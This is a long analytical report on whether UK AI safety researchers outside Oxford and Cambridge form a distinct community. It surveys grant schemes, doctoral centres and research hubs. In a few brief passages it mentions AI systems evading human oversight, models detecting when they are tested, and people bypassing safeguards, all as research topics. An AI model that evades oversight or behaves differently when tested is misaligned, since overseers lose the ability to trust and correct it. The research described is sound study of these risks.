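# Is There a Distinct Academic AI Safety Community in the UK Outside Oxford and Cambridge?

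## What would count as a community, and who might belong to it

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially the most capable ones. In the United Kingdom, the universities best known for it have been Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were studying catastrophic risk long before governments took much interest. But researchers at University College London (UCL), Imperial College London, King's College London, Edinburgh and many other British universities also work on AI safety. People disagree about whether these researchers form a community of their own or just work in the same country and share some funders.

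The question is difficult partly because its key terms can be read narrowly or broadly, and "AI safety" has the widest range of meanings. "Academic" can mean someone with a permanent university post, or it can include doctoral students, visiting fellows, and staff of charities and government bodies who publish at the same conferences. "Community" can mean people who know and rely on one another's work, or simply everyone who works in the same field.

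In the narrow sense, AI safety deals with severe risks from advanced systems. These include help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and loss of control, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as the case "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight, falls under this narrow sense. In the wide sense, AI safety covers any harm from a deployed system, even an unfair exam grade.

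The wide sense has serious defenders. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), something close to it appears throughout safety researchers' own discussions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found research on many kinds of risk across the whole life of an AI system, and disputes equating the field with threats to humanity's survival. The review is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if it also covered preprints and blog posts, where much narrow-sense work appears. The field can also be defined by discipline. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research" (quoted in *What Is AI Safety?*). On that definition, a lawyer or a sociologist is outside the field whatever harm they study.

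The British government became much more interested in AI safety in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted a summit of world leaders on the subject at Bletchley Park. At the summit, he announced a government institute for testing advanced AI. Any academic community that grew up in response is therefore about three years old, which is roughly how long a British doctorate takes.

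The number of safety researchers at a single university could vary a lot depending on the definition, as reactions to the summit at King's College London illustrate. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture and society, brought up the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used, which had marked down disadvantaged students, and wanted a public list of the AI systems that government uses. Peta Masters, a research fellow in the science and engineering faculty, suspected the leading developers of hyping the dangers to stay in control, and thought misinformation was the biggest current threat. If these concerns reflect their research, both belong to a wide-sense community and neither obviously belongs to a narrow-sense one. Comments on a summit are thin evidence of what people work on, so this is only an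 illustration.

### The bodies around the universities

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the body Sunak announced at Bletchley. Its staff test leading models before and after release, and they research safeguards, alignment and ways to control a model that may be misaligned. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it also makes research grants. The government added £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Three months earlier it had broken up the science department that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI works mostly on narrow-sense risks, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers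 lurking in AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It has no power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

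UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research. Of its seven research councils, the most relevant here is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose head also leads UKRI's AI programme. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years and calls this its biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030. That is only about 4% of UKRI's whole settlement, which Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* gives as £38.6 billion, and much of the £1.6 billion will go on skills, computing and getting businesses to adopt AI. One of the six priorities in UKRI's strategy is "responsible and trustworthy AI", which groups safety with assurance, explainability and the reduction of bias, and so is close to the wide sense of safety.

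The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a younger public funder, set up to take risks that a research council might not. It hires programme directors to design programmes and choose the teams that carry them out. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records more than 200 teams and £514 million in active research agreements, on subjects from neurotechnology to weather measurement. Universities received 38% of the money ARIA awarded that year, so an "ARIA-funded researcher" may well not be an academic. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme closest to AI safety, which has £59 million and now aims to have AI agents model and verify critical systems, with machine-checked proofs that software has the security properties its builders want. ARIA cancelled one large part of the original plan, an £18 million award to a non-profit for machine-learning work on AI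 systems with verifiable safety guarantees.

The frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models, are not academic by any definition, but they recruit from the same pool of people as academia. Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK, not only on safety, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI had about 200 staff in London in April 2026, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* describes a King's Cross site with room for 544. OpenAI wants London to be its largest research hub outside the United States, and its research chief, Mark Chen, gave Britain's leading universities as one of the reasons, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026).

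London also has smaller organisations that belong to neither the state nor the big labs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an ecosystem that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. Their examples include no universities, only a think tank (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and two firms (Apollo Research and Faculty AI).

Seven universities outside Oxford and Cambridge recur in discussions of British safety research: UCL, Imperial, King's, Edinburgh, Bristol, Southampton and York. The first three are in London, a short journey from AISI's offices on Parliament Square, and the other four are elsewhere in the UK. Well over a hundred other institutions are also outside Oxford and Cambridge. Working outside those two universities gives a lecturer at Southampton no special reason to feel kinship with one at York, so any bond between them would have to come from something else.

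### Six tests

No national census or network study of these researchers seems to exist, but six kinds of indirect evidence are available.

**Common funders.** Funding from the same few bodies for safety work at many of these universities would be evidence of a community, especially if the awards required recipients to work together. Scattered awards to single groups would be evidence against one, as would funders supporting Oxford or Berkeley on exactly the same terms. Taken alone, this is the weakest of the six criteria, because sharing a funder does not make people a community.

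One sign of a community is a **lasting organisation**, meaning a research centre, doctoral programme or network that spans several universities and survives the end of its first grant and the departure of its founder. A centre that closes when its funding ends is evidence against a community. A healthy centre whose members all work on one campus is evidence of a good department, but little evidence of a wider community.

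**Movement of people.** Researchers who move among the universities, AISI and the labs take contacts and habits with them. An academic community would have people moving into the universities as well as out of them. If people only ever leave, the universities are training them for somebody else's community. AISI advertises "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" among its staff. Oxford is the only British university named, though this is a recruiting pitch and not a staff list. People can also move without resigning. Jade Leung, who helped to build AISI, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford alongside that role, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

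**Recruitment of students.** A community has to replace its members. It would be strong evidence of one if students discovered the subject at, say, Bristol, found a supervisor there or at another university in the group, and stayed on to teach. If student groups were lively but their best members all left for Oxford, California or an AI lab, that would suggest that students are interested but have little academic community to join.

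Joint publication is the most direct test of whether people collaborate, because writing a paper together takes months and leaves a public record. If authors at these universities wrote with one another more often than their numbers alone would predict, that would be evidence of a community. Finding that their co-authors are mostly in their own departments, at Oxford or abroad would count against one. Network researchers call the share of links that stay inside a group its homophily.

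**A shared name for the work** would be one sign of a community, because members can usually say what kind of work they share. It would count as evidence for a community if researchers at Edinburgh, York and King's all described their work in the same words and recognised each other by them, and as evidence against one if "alignment", "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" each had separate conferences and reading lists. But names can mislead, because grant applicants adopt the funder's current term, and researchers who use different terms may be working on the same problems.

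These tests conflate coherence, which is whether the members work with one another, with distinctness, which is whether they are separate from Oxbridge, from London's non-university groups and from the field abroad. A group can have either without the other. Suppose twenty researchers at UCL, Bristol and Edinburgh write papers together every year, and write just as many with colleagues at Oxford and Apollo Research. They would be coherent but not distinct. If another twenty never worked with Oxford, with anyone abroad or with each other, they would be distinct, but too disconnected from one another to count as a community.

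A community also has to be distinct from each neighbouring group separately. It might have little to do with Oxford and still be indistinguishable from its collaborators in the United States. AISI's *Academic Engagement* page, which predates the change of name, gives three examples of university collaborations, with Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Three examples can't settle the question, but they suggest that a British body looking for academic partners doesn't start from the category "British, outside Oxbridge".

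### Three possible answers

One answer is that a distinct community exists, and the best case for it starts from institutions that few other countries can match. The Star reports that Britain's state institute is larger and better funded than its American counterpart. Britain also has an agency that has put £59 million into a single programme on verification, and a research council with trustworthy AI among its priorities. Academics who apply to the same calls, sit on the same panels and send their students to the same places will come to know one another. Those outside Oxbridge would have an extra reason to band together, since they lacked the institutes and reputation that Oxford and Cambridge had before 2023. On this view the community is real and would be missed, though it is young and still thin in places.

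The second answer is that these researchers are the British part of an international field. Its defenders can argue that safety researchers read the same preprints and go to the same conferences wherever they live, and that the most important employers are American-owned. Even public funding is mixed with foreign and private money. UKRI and ARIA back AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, an Australian government department, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as backers. On this view, an alignment researcher at Imperial would have closer colleagues in Berkeley than in most of Imperial's own computing department. Such researchers can be well funded and good at their jobs even if living in the UK has little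 to do with whom they work with.

The remaining answer is that there are several communities, divided mainly by subject. Someone who tries to stop a language model deceiving its users, an engineer who certifies the software in a driverless car and a scholar of algorithms in the welfare system differ in training, in where they publish and in what they count as harm. Each may belong to a close-knit group, some of them British and others international. A funder's heading such as "responsible and trustworthy AI" can cover all three people even if they have no contact with each other. Bunz said something similar in 2023 about the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the Bletchley summit, which had "brought together different communities, insights, and concerns". If there are several communities, a search for a single one would combine groups that have little to do with each other,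 and would find weaker ties than exist within any of them.

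## Grant awards: who paid for the work and who received the money

Funding is the easiest of the six kinds of evidence to examine, because public funders publish the names of many of the people they pay. Most award lists also name each project's partner institutions, which gives a first look at who works with whom, and the project titles give some idea of what each funder counts as safety. The main lists come from AISI and ARIA. UKRI helped AISI choose projects for one scheme and put money into another. It also funds related work under other names, such as Responsible AI UK.

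### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI announced its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. "Systemic safety" is AISI's term for protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport networks, rather than fixing the AI model itself. More than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits in Britain and abroad sent in applications. Two parts of UKRI, EPSRC and Innovate UK (which supports research in business), led the evaluation. More than 150 external reviewers narrowed the field to 82 applications, which a panel led by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security firm NCC Group, judged on merit and potential impact. AISI then chose 20, fewer than 7% of all applications, and each project received a seed grant of up to £200,000 for about a year's work, according to the UK AI Security Institute's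 *Strengthening AI resilience*.

Thirteen of the 20 projects have a university outside Oxford and Cambridge as their first-named institution. Three have Oxford and one has Cambridge. The other three have the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the health technology company Newtons Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety.

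Those 13 projects are spread across 11 lead universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and only Edinburgh and King's lead two each. Six of the 13 come from the seven universities that recur in discussions of British safety research. The rest come from Nottingham, East Anglia, Queen Mary University of London, Ulster, Glasgow, Coventry and Leeds, so the usual seven are a poor guide to who received this money. But Oxford leads more projects than any other university, and Oxford and Cambridge together lead almost a quarter of the 17 university projects, a large share for two institutions out of well over a hundred. AISI's announcement doesn't include the number of applications from each university, so it's unclear whether Oxford submitted better bids or just more of them.

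The grants are spread across many universities, but few projects are collaborations. Nine of the 13 projects name a single university with no partner. King's has a project with two firms, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics. The other three each join two universities outside Oxbridge: East Anglia with Sussex, Glasgow with Edinburgh, and Southampton with UCL. Southampton and UCL also have an Australian partner, Queensland University of Technology, and Cambridge has a partner in nearby Anglia Ruskin University. That makes six pairings that include at least one UK university outside Oxford and Cambridge. Three are between two such universities, two are with Queensland and one is with Cambridge. Six pairings are too few for statistics, and AISI names only project leads, so an adviser or junior colleague at another university would not show up. £200,000 is also not much to divide between universities.

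Still, three of the single-university projects address almost the same question. At Edinburgh, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen study how AI agents (systems that act with some independence) behave in competitive and cooperative games. Yali Du at King's evaluates how well groups of generative agents cooperate. Syed Zaidi and colleagues at Leeds study strategy and cooperation among agents in telecom networks. AISI lists no partnership between any of the three universities, whereas in a close-knit community some of these researchers would probably have applied together. They may well read one another's papers, though, and a call for small grants may have encouraged small teams.

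The projects can also be sorted by whether they concern the behaviour of advanced AI or how a particular sector uses AI. The sorting below is rough because it relies on titles and short descriptions, and several projects could fit one row higher or lower.

| What the project concerns | All 20 projects | The 13 led from UK universities outside Oxbridge |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced AI systems behave or make choices | 5 | 3 |
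| AI in a particular sector or workplace | 8 | 5 |
| Privacy, disinformation, secure infrastructure, incident reporting and unclear titles | 7 | 5 |

The top row contains the Edinburgh, King's and Leeds projects on cooperation, plus two from Oxford, one on agents that operate a computer and one on how an AI should choose when neither option is better. The middle row includes projects on synthetic training data for driverless cars (Coventry), AI in judicial decisions (Ulster) and investment advice (Edinburgh). In the bottom row, Southampton and UCL are studying models that can work out where a photograph was taken. Also in that row, Imperial is building a way to run AI models confidentially, and Carl Macrae at Nottingham is designing a process for investigating AI safety incidents.

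All 13 projects count as safety work in the wide sense, but at most three do in the narrow sense, and even those are more about collusion and cooperation than loss of control. This is partly because AISI asked for work on systemic safety. The small number of narrow-sense projects is therefore weak evidence that these universities don't do such work.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a better source on the narrow sense. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 to fund research on two problems: preventing AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve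 their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. AISI made 60 awards after expert reviewers and a moderation board had examined the full proposals, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund was £27 million, or about £450,000 a project, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Besides the public bodies and companies named in the previous section, the backers include Microsoft, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and philanthropic or investment funds such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

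The winners come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The most important figure for this question, the number of winners at British universities inside and outside Oxbridge, is missing. AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees but gives no breakdown by university. Without that list, the evidence is limited to the awards that AISI or the winners have publicised.

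AISI chose three projects to show the range of its portfolio. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make it easier to predict which solution a training process will settle on. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more Stanford awards. Ben Van Roy is writing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of the data needed for agents to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that three investigators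 in Germany received a two-year grant, which pays for five full-time researchers, to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

None of these six projects has a British lead. They are weak evidence about the other 54, because AISI presumably chose its examples to advertise the fund's international reach and the rest come from the winners' own news pages. They do show that a British funder of alignment research was willing to spend large sums abroad. The Tübingen award supports more people for longer than a Systemic grant of £200,000 plausibly could.

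The choice of advisers supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven experts who guide the fund's direction. Five hold posts at North American universities (Boston, New York, Berkeley, Montréal and Carnegie Mellon), one runs the American non-profit Redwood Research, and one is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that one of the five, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board. If British universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, had a recognised group of senior alignment researchers, one would expect AISI to have chosen at least one of them. British academics may be absent because they were likely applicants and advising a fund while bidding for its money is awkward, but Americans and Canadians could apply too.

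The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was probably not looking for an existing community. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its staff explained that they had deliberately chosen areas which "the AI safety community currently underrates". In *The Alignment Project*, a notice on the government's grants website, AISI welcomed people who were just beginning to explore the subject and hoped for expertise from fields whose researchers might never have considered it. This approach is sensible for a funder that wants new ideas, but it makes a grant poor proof that the winner already belonged to a safety community. An economist who wins one might join the field for good, or might do one project and return to economics.

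Continuity has also been a problem. When AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other grant programmes for academics. The notice gives no reason for the change, which came around the time the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. It is unclear whether the two are related.

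### The Challenge Fund and philanthropic money

AISI opened a third scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, between these two. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes it as a £5 million programme for research on questions such as how to stop people bypassing a model's safeguards. Academic institutions and non-profits in any country can apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. The fund would cover 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum.

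Applicants to the Challenge Fund first submit an expression of interest to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If shortlisted, they work with an AISI researcher, the "research sponsor", to improve the full proposal, usually over about two weeks. Winners report on milestones, attend progress meetings with AISI and are normally paid monthly in arrears. AISI's *Grants*, the source for these rules, describes the Systemic scheme's objectives in some detail but names no recipients of the Challenge Fund. The official notice in Contracts Finder (2025) refers to funding experts around the world. The Challenge Fund therefore adds to the evidence on how AISI deals with academics, but does not yet show how many of them are at British universities.

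Philanthropic research grants are harder to trace than public ones. Some of the money passes through the Alignment Project, which pools it with corporate and government money. Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's philanthropic backers, describes the recipients as academic researchers working on "understudied but essential challenges". A professor at Bristol who won an Alignment Project award would have all three kinds of support at once, so it would make little sense to assign that person to a philanthropic or a state network. Foundations can also pay a university group directly, and none of the lists here include such awards. The public lists therefore probably understate the narrow-sense work at these universities, though it is hard to guess by how much.

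### ARIA's awards

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has produced a list that is almost as informative as the Systemic one, but covers a different part of the subject. The programme's theory projects are meant to supply a language in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models (mathematical descriptions of parts of the world), specifications of what must or must not happen there, and proof certificates. Suppose *C* is the software controlling an electricity network, *W* is the model of the network, and *S* is the requirement that the voltage stays within safe limits. The certificate is an argument that *C*, operating in *W*, satisfies *S*. A computer can check the argument quickly, so an engineer doesn't have to trust whichever AI system wrote *C*. The guarantee is only as good as *W*, and much of the research is about representing uncertainty in the model accurately.

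ARIA had planned to spend up to £3.5 million on this theory in the first year, across 10 to 16 awards, but eventually listed 22 projects. Ten have leads at British universities outside Oxbridge: two at UCL and one each at Edinburgh, York, Southampton, Bristol, Birmingham, Sussex, Manchester and Kent. Three have leads at Oxford and none at Cambridge. The other nine belong to small companies and non-profits, independent researchers, and universities in Pisa and Tallinn.

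The programme also funds a smaller group of six teams working on law, economics and politics, none of them at Oxford or Cambridge. One team, at Birmingham, works with a German research centre on checking an AI system's safety without exposing private information. At Warwick, Markus Brill studies how to combine different people's safety preferences. ARIA's newer Scaling Trust programme, with nearly £50 million, funds ways to let AI agents deal with each other securely. Its *Funded projects* page lists seven projects that build tools, including two from Cambridge and one from Edinburgh.

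| Award list | Led from UK universities outside Oxbridge | Led from Oxford or Cambridge | Led from elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI (theory) | 10 | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI (law, economics and politics) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust (tools) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Across the four lists, 22 universities outside Oxbridge appear as leads or partners, including all seven that are usually named. This is decent evidence that funders find people worth funding in many places. The count doesn't measure these universities' share of British safety research, because the lists leave out the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and EPSRC's ordinary funding.

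No project lead on AISI's Systemic list appears on any of the three ARIA lists. Edinburgh, UCL, Southampton and Sussex all hold both Systemic and Safeguarded AI awards, but different people lead the projects. At Edinburgh, for example, AISI funds work on agents in games and on investment advice. For ARIA, Ohad Kammar led Edinburgh's project on the core representation for Safeguarded AI, and Tariq Elahi leads its project in Scaling Trust. Among the universities covered here, only Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham leads projects on two of the lists, both of them ARIA's.

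Some of this is to be expected, because few academics hold several new grants at once, the lists omit most team members, and the calls were for different things. But if a single community ran across these universities, some of its prominent members should appear under more than one heading. The pattern looks more like two separate groups working at the same universities, which favours the view that Britain has several communities divided by subject.

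ARIA's grantees also have a much stronger reason to work together than AISI's do. The theory teams are meant to produce a single document, a definition of the new languages about as long as a dissertation. Twenty-two teams will have to argue over that definition, and people who do that for a year or two tend to get to know each other well, so this is the most likely place for a common funder to create a community. But that community would not fit this report's question well. Its members would share an interest in category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together) and formal proof, and they would include people from Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn and several with no university. Of the ten theory projects in the first column, only the one led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya (Southampton and Heriot-Watt) and Robert Atkey (Strathclyde) joins leads from different British universities.

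In its call for the machine-learning part of the programme, which it later cancelled, ARIA also said it was exploring joint workshops, long research visits and online working groups with counterpart agencies in other countries. These would have made the theory researchers more closely connected and less distinctly British.

The group may soon change. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that could use its tools, and decided to broaden the tools instead. The programme's leadership changed in 2026, and ARIA described a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Safeguarded AI listed Kammar's project and both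 of UCL's as closed, while those at York, Southampton, Bristol and Birmingham were still active. Theory had never been the expensive part of the programme, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a budget of £14.2 million for building the software platform and its interfaces, which ARIA expected to divide among only three to six teams.

### Whether a shared funder makes a community

Shared funding may create a community because researchers who apply to the same calls and sit on the same panels become familiar with one another. Grantees also gain a common interest in their field's survival, and many academic fields began when a research council decided to fund a subject.

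AISI's rules suggest that its grantees are separate clients of one office more than members of a community. In the Challenge Fund, an AISI research sponsor helps each applicant individually, and the winners report to AISI. In the Alignment Project, the UK government promises grantees continuing mentorship from AISI's scientists. This support is generous and probably more useful to a newcomer than another workshop would be, but it connects each project to AISI rather than to other projects. Twenty grantees have 20 links to AISI and 190 possible links among themselves. A community consists of the links among grantees, which could remain if AISI closed.

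Joint awards are the best available sign of those other links. Only four on the Systemic and Safeguarded AI theory lists connect leads at different British universities outside Oxbridge, and even these links can't confidently be credited to the funder. Partners have to find each other before they apply, so a joint grant is usually evidence that they already knew each other. The Systemic scheme did aim to encourage partnerships, but between researchers, policymakers and industry. The King's project with two robotics and maritime firms fits that aim better than a link between two universities would.

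AISI's three schemes may share a pool of applicants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether unsuccessful applicants to the Systemic scheme or the Challenge Fund could reuse their applications, which suggests that someone expected some researchers to apply again. Repeat applicants have a client's relationship with AISI and know its forms, but they need not have met any other applicant.

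AISI asks for Challenge Fund proposals that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting public money, but it selects for work that may stop when the grant ends. The Systemic awards last about a year each, which is too short to support a student through a whole doctorate. A university that wanted to build a lasting group would need other funding, of the kind that goes to centres. For comparison, new AI labs at Oxford and UCL received £60 million in June 2026 (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

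Some people close to AISI doubt that scattering researchers is the best way to do this work. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of a new organisation that brings together people from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, argues that science moves fastest when very talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly". Its main example is the two groups' own experience of working together. If this is right, 13 small grants to 11 universities fund a variety of useful projects but don't provide the daily contact from which a community might grow. However, small grants let a funder try many ideas cheaply and discover people it would otherwise never have heard of, whether in Ulster, Coventry or London.

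ARIA's latest funding call can help strangers find collaborators, but the result may not be an academic community. As of December 2026, ARIA is accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Applicants who lack a collaborator can post their details on a "teaming platform" and look for one. The call is open to companies and non-profits as well as universities, and ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects. Teams will work in eight-week sprints while a central partner attacks what they build. A university group can compete, but the partner it needs may be a security company.

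## Research centres, doctoral programmes and national networks

The closest thing to a lasting, cross-university organisation for AI safety outside Oxford and Cambridge is a doctoral centre that King's and Imperial opened in 2019, but it seems to have stopped taking joint cohorts after 2023. Most of the larger organisations cover AI in general, and most include Oxford or Cambridge.

| Organisation | Lead and university partners | Dates | Money | Stated purpose | Is AI safety the main object? |
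|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI | King's, with Imperial | First cohort 2019, last known cohort 2023 | Part of a £100 million UK investment, plus over £1 million from industry | Doctoral training in symbolic methods for safe and trusted AI | Yes |
| STaR-AI doctoral programme | King's alone | Successor to the centre above | Not stated | Doctoral training in safe, trusted and responsible AI | Partly |
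| Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab | Imperial, with an associate director from Cambridge | 2026, for five years | Not stated | Safety, reliability and societal impact of AI | Partly |
| Nine EPSRC AI hubs | 27 universities; eight hubs have leads outside Oxbridge | From 2024 | £80 million | Mathematics of AI, and AI for science, engineering and real-world data | No |
| SOFAIR | UCL, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh | 2026, for six years | Share of up to £60 million | Open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware | No |
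| BOLD | Oxford, with UCL and Imperial | 2026, for six years | Share of up to £60 million | New ways for AI to learn | No |
| Alan Turing Institute | Founders: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick | Since 2015 | £15 million a year in core funding (2023) | National institute for data science and AI | No |

### The doctoral centre at King's and Imperial

In February 2019, UKRI chose King's College London to lead the Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Safe and Trusted AI as part of a national investment in AI (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). This was more than four years before the Bletchley summit, so at least some British academics were organising around the safety of AI before the government took it up.

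Students spend four years on a doctorate and register at whichever of the two universities employs their main supervisor, but they can use the facilities of both. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* also lists shared lab space, an annual retreat, regular seminars, a hackathon and a group project with industrial partners. This builds a community much better than a research grant does, because people who train together for four years usually stay in touch, and some of them will presumably hire one another later.

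The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which a system stores information as explicit statements and rules. If a hospital robot plans its routes this way, an engineer can use logic to check that no permitted sequence of moves takes the robot into an operating theatre. This is far harder to do for a language model, which stores information across billions of numbers. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts* calls a system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". Under that definition, deception by a chatbot could also count as a safety problem, but the centre's methods are better suited to systems like the robot.

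Its students have worked on a wider range of topics than this suggests. In 2022, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, Mackenzie Jorgensen presented a paper on the impacts of "supposedly fair" classification systems, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli presented one on classifying ethical arguments, and Jazon Szabo contributed to one on value alignment. Szabo's topic is the closest of the three to AI safety in the narrow sense. All three were in the same programme, which is some evidence that one organisation can include different kinds of safety researcher.

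The centre admitted students every year from 2019, with 14 in its fourth cohort (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2022) and 20 in its fifth (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). If the earlier cohorts were of similar size, it has admitted roughly 70 to 100 students in total. The fifth cohort should finish around autumn 2027.

There is no sign of a sixth. An undated notice, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now*, instead offers at least four "aligned" studentships, whose holders take part in the centre's activities but are funded from elsewhere. These students must register at King's. King's has also started a successor, the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), without Imperial as a partner. Its supervisors come from informatics, digital humanities and law, and King's College London says it will train "experts in responsible AI", with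 projects ranging from verification techniques to the effect of AI on work.

The programme's first grant has probably ended, and the programme survived by becoming one university's programme with a broader subject. UKRI had meanwhile put £117 million into 12 new doctoral centres in AI, according to the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). York's safety engineers have one of these centres. Doctoral training in safe AI therefore continues outside Oxford and Cambridge, but King's and York train their students separately.

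### Imperial's industrial lab and the EPSRC hubs

Imperial's newest safety organisation is the Frontier AI Research Lab, which it launched in May 2026 with Thomson Reuters, a company that sells information and software to lawyers and others. Langley (2026), in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*, describes a lab with a growing group of doctoral students, shared computing and access to the company's data. Its director, Alessandra Russo of Imperial, wants to know how to make AI systems reliably truthful, how people can keep meaningful oversight of systems that act autonomously, and how to share productivity gains fairly. The question about oversight is close to alignment, but the one about productivity gains is not.

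This lab is unusual in putting safety first among its aims, but it is also developing a large language model that it hoped would compete with the world's best. The two activities can go together, since it is hard to study how a model is trained without training one, but they could also compete for staff and computers. Russo's two associate directors are Jonathan Schwarz, who heads AI research at Thomson Reuters, and Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge, so the leadership of this Imperial lab is not entirely outside Oxbridge.

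The nine EPSRC hubs have far more members. Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs* lists 25 universities outside Oxford and Cambridge as leads or partners, from Aberdeen to Exeter. The hubs routinely connect these universities with each other, which the small AISI grants rarely did. Imperial belongs to seven of the nine hubs, and Edinburgh and Bristol belong to four each. York, which has a long record in safety engineering, belongs to none.

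Four hubs have purposes that would fit under trustworthy AI, the work of making systems dependable enough to rely on:

- The Gen AI Hub, led by UCL, wants to make generative models more reliable and trustworthy, as well as easier to customise.
- INFORMED-AI, led by Bristol, uses information theory to study the limits of AI, with the aim of improving reliability and privacy.
- The National Edge AI Hub, led by Newcastle, protects data and learning algorithms from cyberattacks when the computing happens close to where the data is collected.
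- CHAI, led by Edinburgh, works on AI for healthcare that can explain its conclusions about cause and effect.

None of the nine hubs has AI safety in its name or as its main purpose. The other five cover subjects such as chemistry, electronics and probability. Members may well do safety research inside a hub, but the hub would connect them more with chemists or statisticians than with other safety researchers.

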